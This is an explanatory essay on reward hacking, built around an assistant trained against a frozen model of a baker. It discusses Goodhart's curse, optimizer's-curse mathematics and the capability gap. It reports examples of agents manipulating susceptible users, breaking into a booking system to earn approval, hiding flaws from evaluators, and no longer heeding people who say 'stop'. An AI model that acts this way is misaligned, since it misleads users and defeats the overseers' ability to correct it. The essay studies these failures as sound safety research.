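# When an AI agent is more capable than the human model that scores it

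## Background: scoring an agent with a model of a person

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can compute the score for tasks that have an answer key. Most of what people want from an assistant has no answer key, so the score has to come from a person's judgement. One way to get enough judgements is to train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as scores. The system being trained is the agent (machine-learning papers often call it the policy). Whatever assigns the score is the evaluator, and an evaluator that predicts how a person would rate something is a human model.

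Suppose Ruth owns a bakery and has to move it to a larger shop over a long weekend. An assistant drafts a plan for the move. A human model, trained on a few hundred of Ruth's earlier ratings, predicts the mark out of ten that she would give the draft. Training then shifts the assistant toward drafts that get high predicted marks. Ruth rates nothing during the assistant's training and sees a plan only after it ends.

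Parts of this already exist. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that learns to predict how a user would reply to each of its drafts, so it can revise them before showing one. Users reply only to the draft they see, so a simulated user replies to the discarded ones, and those replies serve as training targets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train simulators to write what a particular user could have written, and use a language model to judge whether the imitation is believable. This is a looser standard than predicting the mark Ruth would give, because several different marks would be believable coming from her.

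### Why not ask Ruth herself

One reason to score an agent with a model of Ruth is that her time is expensive. The more interesting reason is that an agent scored by a live person can raise its score by influencing the person instead of doing better work. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total. A frozen human model, whose parameters stay fixed throughout training, prevents gradual influence. The agent can't wear it down over a month of conversations or make it dependent, and the rule for scoring drafts stays the same throughout training.

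This protection is limited. If Ruth likes plans more when they compliment her bread, an accurate model of her scores those plans higher. Williams and Carroll's users were also simulated, and manipulating them still earned reward. A frozen model can also be wrong, and its errors then stay the same throughout training.

### Mispredicting Ruth, and predicting a mistaken Ruth

Suppose Ruth hates long plans but the human model doesn't reflect this, so it mispredicts her score for a long draft, giving it an eight when she would give it a four. Now suppose the plan has the ovens running on Monday morning, but the gas inspector can't come until Wednesday, and Ruth doesn't know the new shop needs an inspection. She would give the plan a nine, so a model that predicts a nine is accurate even though the plan is bad.

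Write $M$ for the predicted mark, $H$ for the mark Ruth would actually give, and $V$ for what the plan is worth to her (for instance, the mark she would give afterwards, knowing how the weekend went). The evaluator's error is $M - V$, and it splits in two:

$$M - V = (M - H) + (H - V)$$

More data about Ruth shrinks the prediction error, $M - H$, but not Ruth's own error, $H - V$, so a perfect model of her would still include all of her error in the score. The two errors can also cancel. For example, a model that generally gives tight schedules low scores might mark the oven plan down when Ruth wouldn't. It would then predict Ruth's judgment less accurately but evaluate the plan more accurately.

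Researchers call models of individual people digital twins, and estimates of their prediction error depend a good deal on how it is measured. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) collects the favourable figures. Twins built from interviews and surveys reproduced people's survey answers at 86% of the rate at which those people reproduced their own answers on a retest, and a second set of twins reached about 88% on the same measure. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, using twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. The same language model scored 0.746 when given only demographic facts about the person and 0.734 when given no facts at all, while random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the twins' accuracy was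 therefore possible without any knowledge of the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that a low average error on personality questionnaires often meant only that the model had stayed close to how people in general score.

Peng and colleagues also report the correlation between twins and their humans, which averaged 0.20 (demographics alone gave 0.145). This correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others on a given question have twins who do too. To score an assistant, the model instead has to put several plans in the order Ruth would. If bakers mostly agree about plans, a model could do this with hardly any idea of what sets Ruth apart. The low correlation is therefore evidence against the claim that the model represents Ruth in particular, but weaker evidence about how well it would rank her plans.

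*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measures the person's own error in an experiment close to the bakery case. It showed 126 people pairs of model-written plans for answering multi-step questions. People picked the plan they thought would help them more, then worked through one of the two, assigned at random. Helpfulness combined accuracy and speed, adjusted for the skill of whoever used the plan. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time on maths questions and 56% on trivia, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Six reward models, which are networks trained on preference data to return a numerical score, picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time. On trivia, all six agreed more with people's preferences than with what had helped people; on maths, only some did. Both plans in a pair usually beat having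 no plan, so these were hard choices, and a plan that omits the gas inspector might be easier to spot.

The problem gets worse when the person can't see what happened. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024) describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system, replaces somebody else's name with the user's, and gets a thumbs up from the user, who knows only that there is a table. Scott Emmons gave Filan a similar example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, in which a child whose parents tell him to clean the house sweeps the dirt under the couch, and the parents think the house is cleaner. A model that predicted the user's or the parents' approval perfectly would only reward these tricks more reliably.

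### Raising the score

The simplest way to use an evaluator is best-of-N, in which the assistant writes N drafts, the human model scores them, and the assistant returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the assistant itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores are used to update the assistant's parameters so that higher-scoring drafts become more probable. The cycle of writing, scoring and updating then repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

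Optimization pressure is how hard a procedure selects for score. It can be measured by counting candidates or training steps, or by how far the trained agent has moved from where it started. That distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which for a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over outputs $y$ that the trained policy produces. Suppose training changes only how often the assistant's drafts open with a compliment to the bread, from one in a thousand to all of them. The divergence is then $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-N, the formula is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which gives about 1.8 nats for picking the best of 16 drafts and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

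*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the KL divergence as a limit on how much training may change the agent. The divergence is a useful measure within one method, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) advises against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization.

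A rising score doesn't show that the agent's plans are getting better. To check whether they are, researchers need a gold standard, which is a measure they treat as the truth, such as whether a program verifies a maths answer. An exploit is an output that scores well only because the evaluator made an error. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, happens when training keeps raising the evaluator's score while the gold-standard score stalls or falls.

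Papers measure reward hacking in different ways. Gao and colleagues look for the point where the gold score peaks and starts to fall. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge and counts a decline in the correlation between its verdicts and the truth as hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracks the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A run can look badly hacked on Wang's measure even if the gold score never rose, which would be a strange case on Gao and colleagues' curve.

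Studies of remedies often report the performance gap recovered. If a weak baseline gets 60% of problems right, a strong ceiling gets 80%, and a new method gets 70%, the method has recovered half the gap.

### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how far the agent's ability exceeds the evaluator's on the task. There is no agreed way to measure it. These are the measures in use:

- The parameter ratio, which is the size of one network over the size of the other. It is easy to get and ignores everything about how well developers trained either one. Wang puts the judge on top, so a ratio above 1 means that the judge is larger.
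- Task accuracy, which means having the evaluator do the agent's job. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7% of the held-out maths problems. The agent started slightly below the judge and soon passed it, so in that experiment the gap changed sign partway through training.
- Skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. A common statistic is the AUC, the chance that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). This is nearest to the evaluator's actual job, but it depends on who wrote the answers. One of Wang's judges had an AUC of 0.740 on a small policy's answers and 0.677 on a larger policy's.
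- Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate. A player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings to measure both skill at a particular oversight game and general capability. Each model gets one game rating as the overseer and another as the system trying to get past the overseer. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The general gap is the overseen system's general rating minus the overseer's, so a positive gap means a stronger agent. Two models with the same general rating can still differ widely in skill at the game. Ratings based on votes also partly measure what people like, a limitation that Engels and colleagues acknowledge and that matters here because the gap is meant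 to measure capability.

The measures can disagree about a single pair of models. Wang trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a judge with 0.6 billion, from another model family. The judge is only 0.39 times the policy's size, but their accuracies are close, at 58.5% for the judge and 61% for the policy. Wang also has a combined measure, the logit of the judge's AUC minus the logit of the policy's accuracy, where the logit of $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Its sign is the reverse of the definition above, so its value of about 0.4 here puts the judge ahead. I would not read much into that lead, because a zero on this scale doesn't mean equal ability. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, while a policy that knows nothing has an accuracy near zero.

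### Stand-ins for a human model

Most experiments relevant to the capability gap do not simulate a named person. Gao and colleagues replace people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and train smaller reward models on its labels. Aouad and colleagues do the same with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Kenton and colleagues ask a judge whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, as does Wang.

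Like Ruth's model, each of these stand-ins is an imperfect, fixed network whose score another network is learning to raise, and that similarity matters most for the objection. The stand-ins can therefore show how the errors of such a network respond to more pressure or to a stronger agent. They can't show how large the errors are in a model of Ruth, and they don't test what happens when the person is mistaken. A maths judge doesn't predict anyone's rating, so its error is measured directly against the truth, without $H$. Where a large reward model supplies the gold standard, its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really intend. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also point out that reward models correlate with one another. If the gold model and the smaller one make the same mistake,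 the experiment records no error where a person might see a large one, and the measured damage is too low.

An agent that becomes more capable than its human model may get more and more of its score from the model's errors, so the arrangement would fail just when the agent becomes most useful. One of the three main replies is to scale the human model together with the agent, so that no large gap opens. Another is to give the evaluator the agent's knowledge of the world, so that if the assistant knows about the gas inspector, the evaluator does too. The third is an analogy with strong models that have learned to do better than the weak models that supervised them, which suggests that a weak evaluator might be good enough.

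## The argument that a stronger agent finds the evaluator's errors

For Ruth's assistant and its frozen human model, the objection rests on five premises:

1. The human model makes errors, so some plans get a higher score than they are worth to Ruth.
2. The assistant is able to write some of these overrated plans.
3. Optimizing for the score makes overrated plans more likely, because it favours high scores however the plans got them.
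4. A more capable assistant can write more of the overrated plans, including some with larger errors.
5. A human model that knows less than the assistant can't notice that a plan is overrated, so the error stays in the score.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that training exploits errors. They apply even to an assistant far less capable than its evaluator, because some exploits, such as complimenting somebody's bread, take little skill. The claim that exploitation grows with the capability gap also needs premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 concerns only the assistant, while premise 5 makes the outcome depend on what the assistant knows and the human model doesn't. As long as the human model stays frozen, the assistant's capability and the gap rise together, so nobody can tell which of them causes a growing error unless the evaluator changes too.

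### How secure the premises are

There is good evidence that evaluators make errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, including state-of-the-art ones, and found new kinds of failure and old ones that had persisted. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a way to search for such errors without first training an agent against the reward model. A language model is given sampled answers and their rewards, and it lists attributes that the reward model may wrongly favour. The researchers measure each suspected bias, and another language model then generates variations to test.

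People make errors of this kind too. Hosking found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that the assertiveness of an answer skewed how many factual errors raters perceived in it. Hosking also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive. If that evidence holds up, premises 1 to 3 are all met in this case. The model doesn't need to understand its raters to write confidently.

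Premise 3 holds only when the human model's error lifts a plan's score above those of the other plans the assistant would have written. Training favours high scores, and an overrated plan doesn't always have one. If a plan is worth two and the human model scores it at six, it still loses to a good plan scored at eight.

The size of the errors also matters. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that advanced AI will be lethal, Eli Tyre asked John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. Wentworth agreed that it needn't be, provided the model is approximately right everywhere. But he worried that human ratings are far from what people want in many situations, and that optimization will reach those situations. Tyre wasn't sure that this covered every case.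 At 20 he had tried to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light books that he could finish quickly. His measure failed even though light books are common. Ruth's human model could go wrong in either way, by slightly overrating compliments in every plan or by badly misjudging a kind of plan that she never rated.

### Where the argument comes from

In the same dialogue, Tyre raised almost exactly the objection that applies to Ruth. He first suggested having people rate a fixed collection of described outcomes and training a reward model on their ratings. He saw little incentive for deception as long as the ratings never went back to the system that wrote the descriptions. Then he noticed that this "just pushes the problem back one step", because somebody will later train an AI against the reward model, and that AI will learn to game it as it would have gamed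 the person.

The general argument is older, and Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named it Goodhart's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the technical explanation site Arbital, presents it as a combination of two older observations. The first, the optimizer's curse, is that the option with the highest estimate is likely to have been overestimated. The second, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The article's example is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so weakened whatever connection there had been between lines of code and productivity.

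Arbital writes $U$ for the proxy that an AI optimizes and $V$ for what people truly value. For Ruth, $U$ is the predicted mark $M$. An AI that searches for options with very high $U$ will tend to find ones where $U$ exceeds $V$, because such options are unusually common among those with high $U$. This can happen without the AI having any ill will towards the people who chose the proxy. Arbital expects the effect to get worse as AI becomes more powerful, since a more powerful AI searches a larger space and can use smaller loopholes. This is premise 4. The article also concedes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

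In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Yudkowsky also argues that people's ability to recognize good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Ngo's post favours having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that produces one English sentence at a time, while a person rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. He grants that the AI can't seize the rating button and cares only about the next rating, but argues that something still goes wrong. Human brains evolved among other humans who were trying to persuade them, he reasons, so their defences should roughly match human persuaders. An AI that searches much harder for a persuasive sentence would get past those defences.

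This reasoning also applies to a human model, which may be easier to mislead than a person. A network that predicts Ruth's marks has no evolutionary history of dealing with persuaders. Its developers trained it on the drafts she happened to rate, so they have little reason to trust it on very different drafts.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an early web search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet". The count worked fairly well for finding omelet recipes among pages that people had already written. Then spammers began creating pages to rank highly, filling their advertisements with the word. The search engine still used the same rule, but it was now ranking pages that nobody would have written without that rule.

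Ngo agreed with nearly all of this and took it as a reason to work on debate, which he hoped would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably judge. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped it would first help to solve alignment.

Another commenter on the post, William_S, described a case in which premise 5 fails. Suppose the AI may output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and a person checks each step without seeing the earlier ones. A harder theorem can take more steps without any step becoming harder to check, so William_S would not expect the AI to fool the checker. An evaluator can therefore know much less than the agent and still catch its mistakes, if each part of the work can be checked separately. Ruth's move is harder to check this way. Every line of the plan to run the ovens on Monday may be fine by itself, because the problem is an inspection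 that none of the lines mention.

### The evaluation-child

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker tell a parable about what happens as the agent gets smarter. A boy has been fooling around at school, and his mother wants him to take his education seriously. In one version, she makes him care about hard work and good behaviour for their own sake. Turner and Baker call this boy value-child. In the other, he becomes evaluation-child, who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. Each day evaluation-child considers various plans, uses a mental model of his mother to predict how she would rate each one, and follows the plan with the highest predicted rating.

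At first the two boys act alike, because working hard is the best way evaluation-child knows to get a good rating. As he grows smarter, his model of his mother begins to include her crush on the gym teacher. The model rates plans that keep him near the teacher a little higher, so he spends a little less of his day working. Much later he understands her way of rating plans well enough to look for its flaws directly. He discovers a plan that his model rates at ten million, where earlier plans got eight or nine. The plan is to scrawl certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head at a particular angle. Value-child is just as intelligent by then, but he wants to work hard and has no reason to look for such a plan.

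The boy optimizes a model of his mother, so he never has to influence her. Keeping Ruth away from her assistant's training therefore doesn't answer this version of the objection. The parable also contains both parts of the evaluator's error. The mother's weakness for the gym teacher is her own mistake, $H - V$. The blackboard symbols are more likely a prediction error, $M - H$, since the real mother would probably be puzzled by them. Better data about her would help only with the symbols.

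### What a more capable agent does differently

"A more capable agent finds more errors" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

A capable agent can produce outputs that a weaker one can't. Where a weak assistant writes a page of instructions for the move, a strong one can write forty pages with costings, delivery contracts and a draft letter to the landlord, and Ruth may never have rated anything like that. Yudkowsky's example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory in which writing repeatedly to one location flips a bit in a nearby one. An evaluator who didn't know the trick could inspect the attacker's code carefully and still see no reason why it should work.

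A more capable agent can also search more efficiently. Suppose two assistants could write exactly the same plans, but one needs a thousand attempts to find a very high-scoring plan and the other needs twenty. The more efficient assistant will exploit the human model sooner. The slower one can catch up if its developers let it write more drafts or train it for longer, so greater efficiency has the same effect as more optimization pressure. Developers can limit it in the same ways, for example by capping how far training may move the assistant from where it started.

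Finally, a capable agent may know more about its evaluator. Yudkowsky calls the errors of human raters "regular, compactly describable, predictable", which also makes them easy to learn. An assistant that has learned that confident wording raises its marks can word every plan confidently. If it also knows about the gas inspector, and knows that the human model doesn't, it can exploit that gap without searching for an error. A similar exploit in computer security is the buffer overflow, an oversized input that overwrites a program's memory so that the program jumps to a location the attacker chose. Random inputs might never do this before the end of the universe, as Yudkowsky points out, but an attacker who understands the program can deliberately write one that does.

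Arbital describes another way that knowledge could make things worse, even if the error in the AI's goal stays the same. Suppose developers define the goal by a faulty formula about human brains. While the AI is unsure what the formula implies it should do, it has reason to listen when people object, because their objections are evidence about their brains. Later it studies brains and works out that the formula implies giving everybody heroin. People shouting "stop" no longer tell it anything new about its goal, so it has no reason to stop.

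Of these effects, better knowledge depends most directly on the gap between the agent and the evaluator. Greater reach comes from the agent's own ability, and a less efficient agent can compensate by writing more drafts, but knowledge of the evaluator's blind spots is by definition knowledge that the evaluator lacks. It is also the advantage that giving the evaluator the agent's knowledge could remove. An evaluator that knew about the inspector would give the oven plan a lower score, but it could still be unable to assess forty pages of unfamiliar contracts.

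### Earning the score honestly

Greater capability can also reduce the benefit of exploiting the evaluator's errors, because a more capable agent is better at the task. An assistant that can't work out how to move two ovens in a weekend may have no way to raise its score except to flatter Ruth. If it becomes able to write a plan that works, it can earn a nine honestly. Flattery then adds less to its score, and because marks stop at ten, it adds nothing once the honest plan is perfect. An exploit can still tie with that plan, in which case the score doesn't favour the honest one.

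Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose sentences get higher ratings than a human's must be searching harder than a human does for sentences that get high ratings. He passes over the possibility that some of the ratings are higher because the AI knows more and its sentences are more useful.

Saying that the exploit "grows" is therefore ambiguous, because the scoring error can grow whether the plans get better or worse. Suppose a weak assistant writes a plan worth five points that scores six, and a stronger assistant writes a plan worth seven that scores nine. The error has doubled from one point to two and makes up a larger share of the score, but Ruth is still better off with the stronger assistant. If an even stronger assistant wrote a plan worth three that scored ten, she would be worse off, and only this last step counts as reward hacking.

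Goodhart's Curse mainly supports the claim that the error grows. Arbital includes a case, credited to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, in which the score and the true value are positively correlated and both follow bell curves. Choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high true value in that case, although the value will be less impressive than the score. Yudkowsky accepts this for well-behaved errors. He expects worse when the evaluator is much less reliable in some regions than in others, because selecting for high scores favours the unreliable regions, and a wider search is more likely to include some. How badly Ruth fares therefore depends on how unevenly the human model's errors are spread over the plans her assistant can write, which the five premises don't specify.

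The evaluator also has to be able to recognize honest work before it can reward it. Suppose an assistant knows that the gas inspector can't come until Wednesday. It could write a plan that keeps the shop closed until then, but a human model without that information might give the plan a seven because of the two lost days of trade. A plan with the ovens on from Monday gets a nine. The assistant's extra knowledge lets it write the honest plan, but it gets a lower score for doing so. It might do better by explaining the inspection in the plan, if the human model predicts that Ruth would believe the explanation and change her mark. The explanation would then close part of the gap between the assistant and the evaluator. How often this works depends on whether the evaluator can recognize a true explanation when given one. That is easier than coming up with the explanation, but still hard when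 a false one would be just as fluent.

### Being trained by a score and aiming at it

The main objection to applying Turner and Baker's parable to a trained agent is that Evaluation-child wants high ratings, while Ruth's assistant may not, even if every change to its parameters came from a rating. Turner and Baker themselves limit the parable to agents whose own motive is a high evaluation, and they exclude the ordinary practice of using evaluations to train a network.

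The difference arises because a high score in training strengthens whatever in the assistant produced the draft. If a draft scored well because the assistant had checked the delivery times, training may leave it with a habit of checking them. Such an assistant needn't represent the human model at all, let alone want to please it. If it became far more intelligent, it could use that intelligence to check delivery times more thoroughly.

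In comments on an alignment research forum, collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, Charles Foster separated two questions that the discussion had been mixing: how the trained agent makes decisions, for instance by searching for the plan with the highest predicted rating, and how developers get an agent that makes decisions in the way they want. He accepted that both the training and the agent's decisions would have to involve very strong selection. In his view, an agent tricking its evaluator is a problem with how the agent decides, so it doesn't automatically count against using an evaluator in training.

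The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Foster that developers need good answers to both questions, and that the problem with evaluators recurs in a slightly different form when developers try to instil values directly. If the human model overrates compliments, training can produce an assistant that compliments Ruth out of habit, without considering her ratings, and she gets the same flattery as she would from an assistant that seeks high ratings. Shah agreed that agents which aim at evaluations have problems, but he did not agree that this ruled them out as the best available approach.

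The participants also disagree about which kind of agent training tends to produce. In his dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth expected that heavy optimization against human ratings would produce an AI that aims at roughly the rating process itself. Tyre thought that such training reinforces a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good, and that the AI would end up with some motivation to do what is good. Neither had evidence to settle this. One point in Wentworth's favour is that language models are trained on a great deal of text about ratings and rewards before anyone starts to reinforce their behaviour, so they already have a concept of pursuing a high score that reinforcement can strengthen.

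A weaker version of the argument holds whatever the assistant's motives are. With best-of-N, the selection happens outside the assistant, so the procedure will tend to return an overrated draft even if the assistant wrote it in good faith. In reinforcement learning, the assistant first has to produce an overrated draft by chance, and training then makes similar drafts more likely. The effect can grow large over hundreds of steps, since a mild compliment that gets a slightly higher score makes a stronger compliment more likely to appear next. A more capable assistant writes more varied drafts, so it may come across more of the human model's errors, though it will also come across more good plans.

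This version doesn't lead to the blackboard symbols. Better knowledge of the evaluator matters much less when an assistant has no interest in its score, because it has no reason to study the human model for flaws, or to keep quiet about the inspector because it knows the human model won't ask. The full parable needs an agent that aims at its evaluations, which training or design could produce. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, which revises its drafts based on predicted replies, is a step towards the designed kind. If its developers told it to keep revising until the predicted reply was as favourable as possible, it would choose plans the same way evaluation-child does.

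## How much evaluator error a search picks up

The optimizer's curse gets stronger as the assistant writes more plans. Suppose it writes several that are all worth the same to Ruth, and the human model's errors average zero. Only the errors then decide which plan wins, so the winner tends to be overrated. Smith and Winkler calculated the size of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten.

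Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's average error (its estimate minus its true value) can't be negative, whatever the options are worth. Let A be the chosen option and B the truly best one. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error is at least as large as B's. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's error averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

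The curse weakens when the options differ a lot in value. If three options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is only 0.07. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, after a mistake in the original simulation made the curse look weaker (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case). Errors that the options share also do less damage, because the same plan wins if the human model overrates every plan by one point.

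### Splitting the winner's score

Now let the drafts differ in value, and let $V$ be a draft's value relative to the average draft, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The draft's score is $V + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $V$ and has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. $V$ and $E$ are both normal, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The highest of $N$ scores averages $m\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $m$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.

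Value accounts for $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variance in scores. For normal variables, the same fraction of any particular score is, on average, true value. Multiplying the winning score by this fraction gives

$$\text{winner's value} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \text{winner's error} = \frac{s^2 m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

The expected maximum $m$ is about 2.51 for 100 drafts and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Drafts ($N$) | Spread of errors ($s$) | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error |
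|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

With $s = 1$, searching through 10,000 drafts instead of 100 adds almost one point of error to the winning score. Ruth is still better off, because the plan's value also rises by almost one point. Error makes up the same share of the winning score regardless of how long the search is. That share is half when $s = 1$ and four fifths when $s = 2$.

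A larger $s$ does hurt Ruth. If the spread of errors doubles from 1 to 2, the draft chosen from 100 loses about 0.65 points of value. Even searching 100 times as many drafts doesn't fully make up the loss, since it yields 1.72 points, against 1.77 before the spread doubled. So if a more capable assistant's plans are harder to score, the extra difficulty can cancel the benefit of a much larger search.

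*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the Regressional form of the law and points out that no imperfect measure avoids it. Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically and combining them with prior expectations. In this model, that means dividing each score by $1+s^2$. The winning score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is the right forecast, but the same draft still wins if $s$ is the same for every draft.

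The discount changes which plan is chosen only when the human model is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with $s = 0.5$, and an unusual plan scores 5 with $s = 2$. After the discount they are worth 2.4 and 1, so the familiar plan wins. To apply the discount, developers would have to know how unreliable the human model is about each sort of plan, and Ben-Haim asks where such probabilities are supposed to come from.

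### Errors that go with value

A human model might score good plans too high and bad plans too low. It might also score some plans too high because of their flaws, as with the plan that ignores the gas inspection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to errors that are correlated with value. If $a$ is the variance of the value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, then among drafts that score above a high threshold $t$ the average value is about

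$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t.$$

When $a = b = 1$ and errors are independent of value, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has a value of 1.77 and an error of 1.77. An exaggerating evaluator, with a correlation of 0.5 between value and error, raises both to 2.17, so it picks a better plan despite making a larger error. An evaluator that favors bad plans, with a correlation of −0.5, lowers both to 1.25. The size of the winner's error is therefore a poor guide to how well Ruth does, even when values and errors are normally distributed.

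Using an evaluator can give a worse result than having none. With $s = 2$ and a correlation of −0.6, $a + c$ is negative, and the highest-scored of 100 drafts is worth 0.31 points less than an average draft. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that values vary more than errors do, which rules this case out.

They also show that the correlation between score and value among only the top-scoring drafts falls to zero as selection gets stricter. They call this effect benign because the average value keeps rising. It affects how to interpret experiments such as those by Kenton and colleagues, which count a falling correlation between verdicts and truth as reward hacking. If training narrows the range of answers the judge sees, that alone could cause some of the fall.

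### Rare, very large errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose instead that the human model scores every draft perfectly, except that one in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its score, whatever the plan is worth. The winner's average value then depends on the number of drafts as follows.

| Drafts | Chance that at least one contains the phrase | Winner's value |
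|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 2.5 |

The winning plan gets worse once the search is large enough to find a draft containing the phrase, because the 20 points for the phrase outweigh everything else in the plan. The winner improves again when so many drafts contain the phrase that differences in quality determine which one wins.

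With heavy-tailed errors, the recovery may never happen. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$, so a longer search keeps finding rarer and larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of value, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's tail, the average value of high-scoring drafts falls back to the average for all drafts as the score threshold rises. This is because a very high score then nearly always comes from a very large error, which is unrelated to the draft's value. If independent errors have thin enough tails, as normal errors do, and value has no upper limit, the average value of high-scoring drafts keeps growing as the threshold rises.

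*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found the same rise and fall when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. It suggests that selection may start to do harm when it keeps a smaller fraction of the options than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and value over all options. For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. Best-of-100 keeps only the top 1%, so a human model that agreed with Ruth almost perfectly on ordinary plans could still be unsafe to optimize if its errors followed a power law.

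Capping the KL divergence doesn't rule this out. If the chance of an error exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1, an error above 1,000 occurs in one draft in a billion. An assistant that produced such drafts 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 15 points, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it produced errors above 100,000 in one draft in 10,000, it would gain the same amount at a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If scores were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats would raise the average by at most 0.55 points.

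Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such policies exist, but training still has to find them. A run that samples a few hundred thousand drafts would be unlikely to include even one of the one-in-a-billion drafts.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and, for the larger one, 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring strings with an optimization method, and the best scored only slightly higher than ordinary text. This is some evidence that reward models have light-tailed errors, but a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million.

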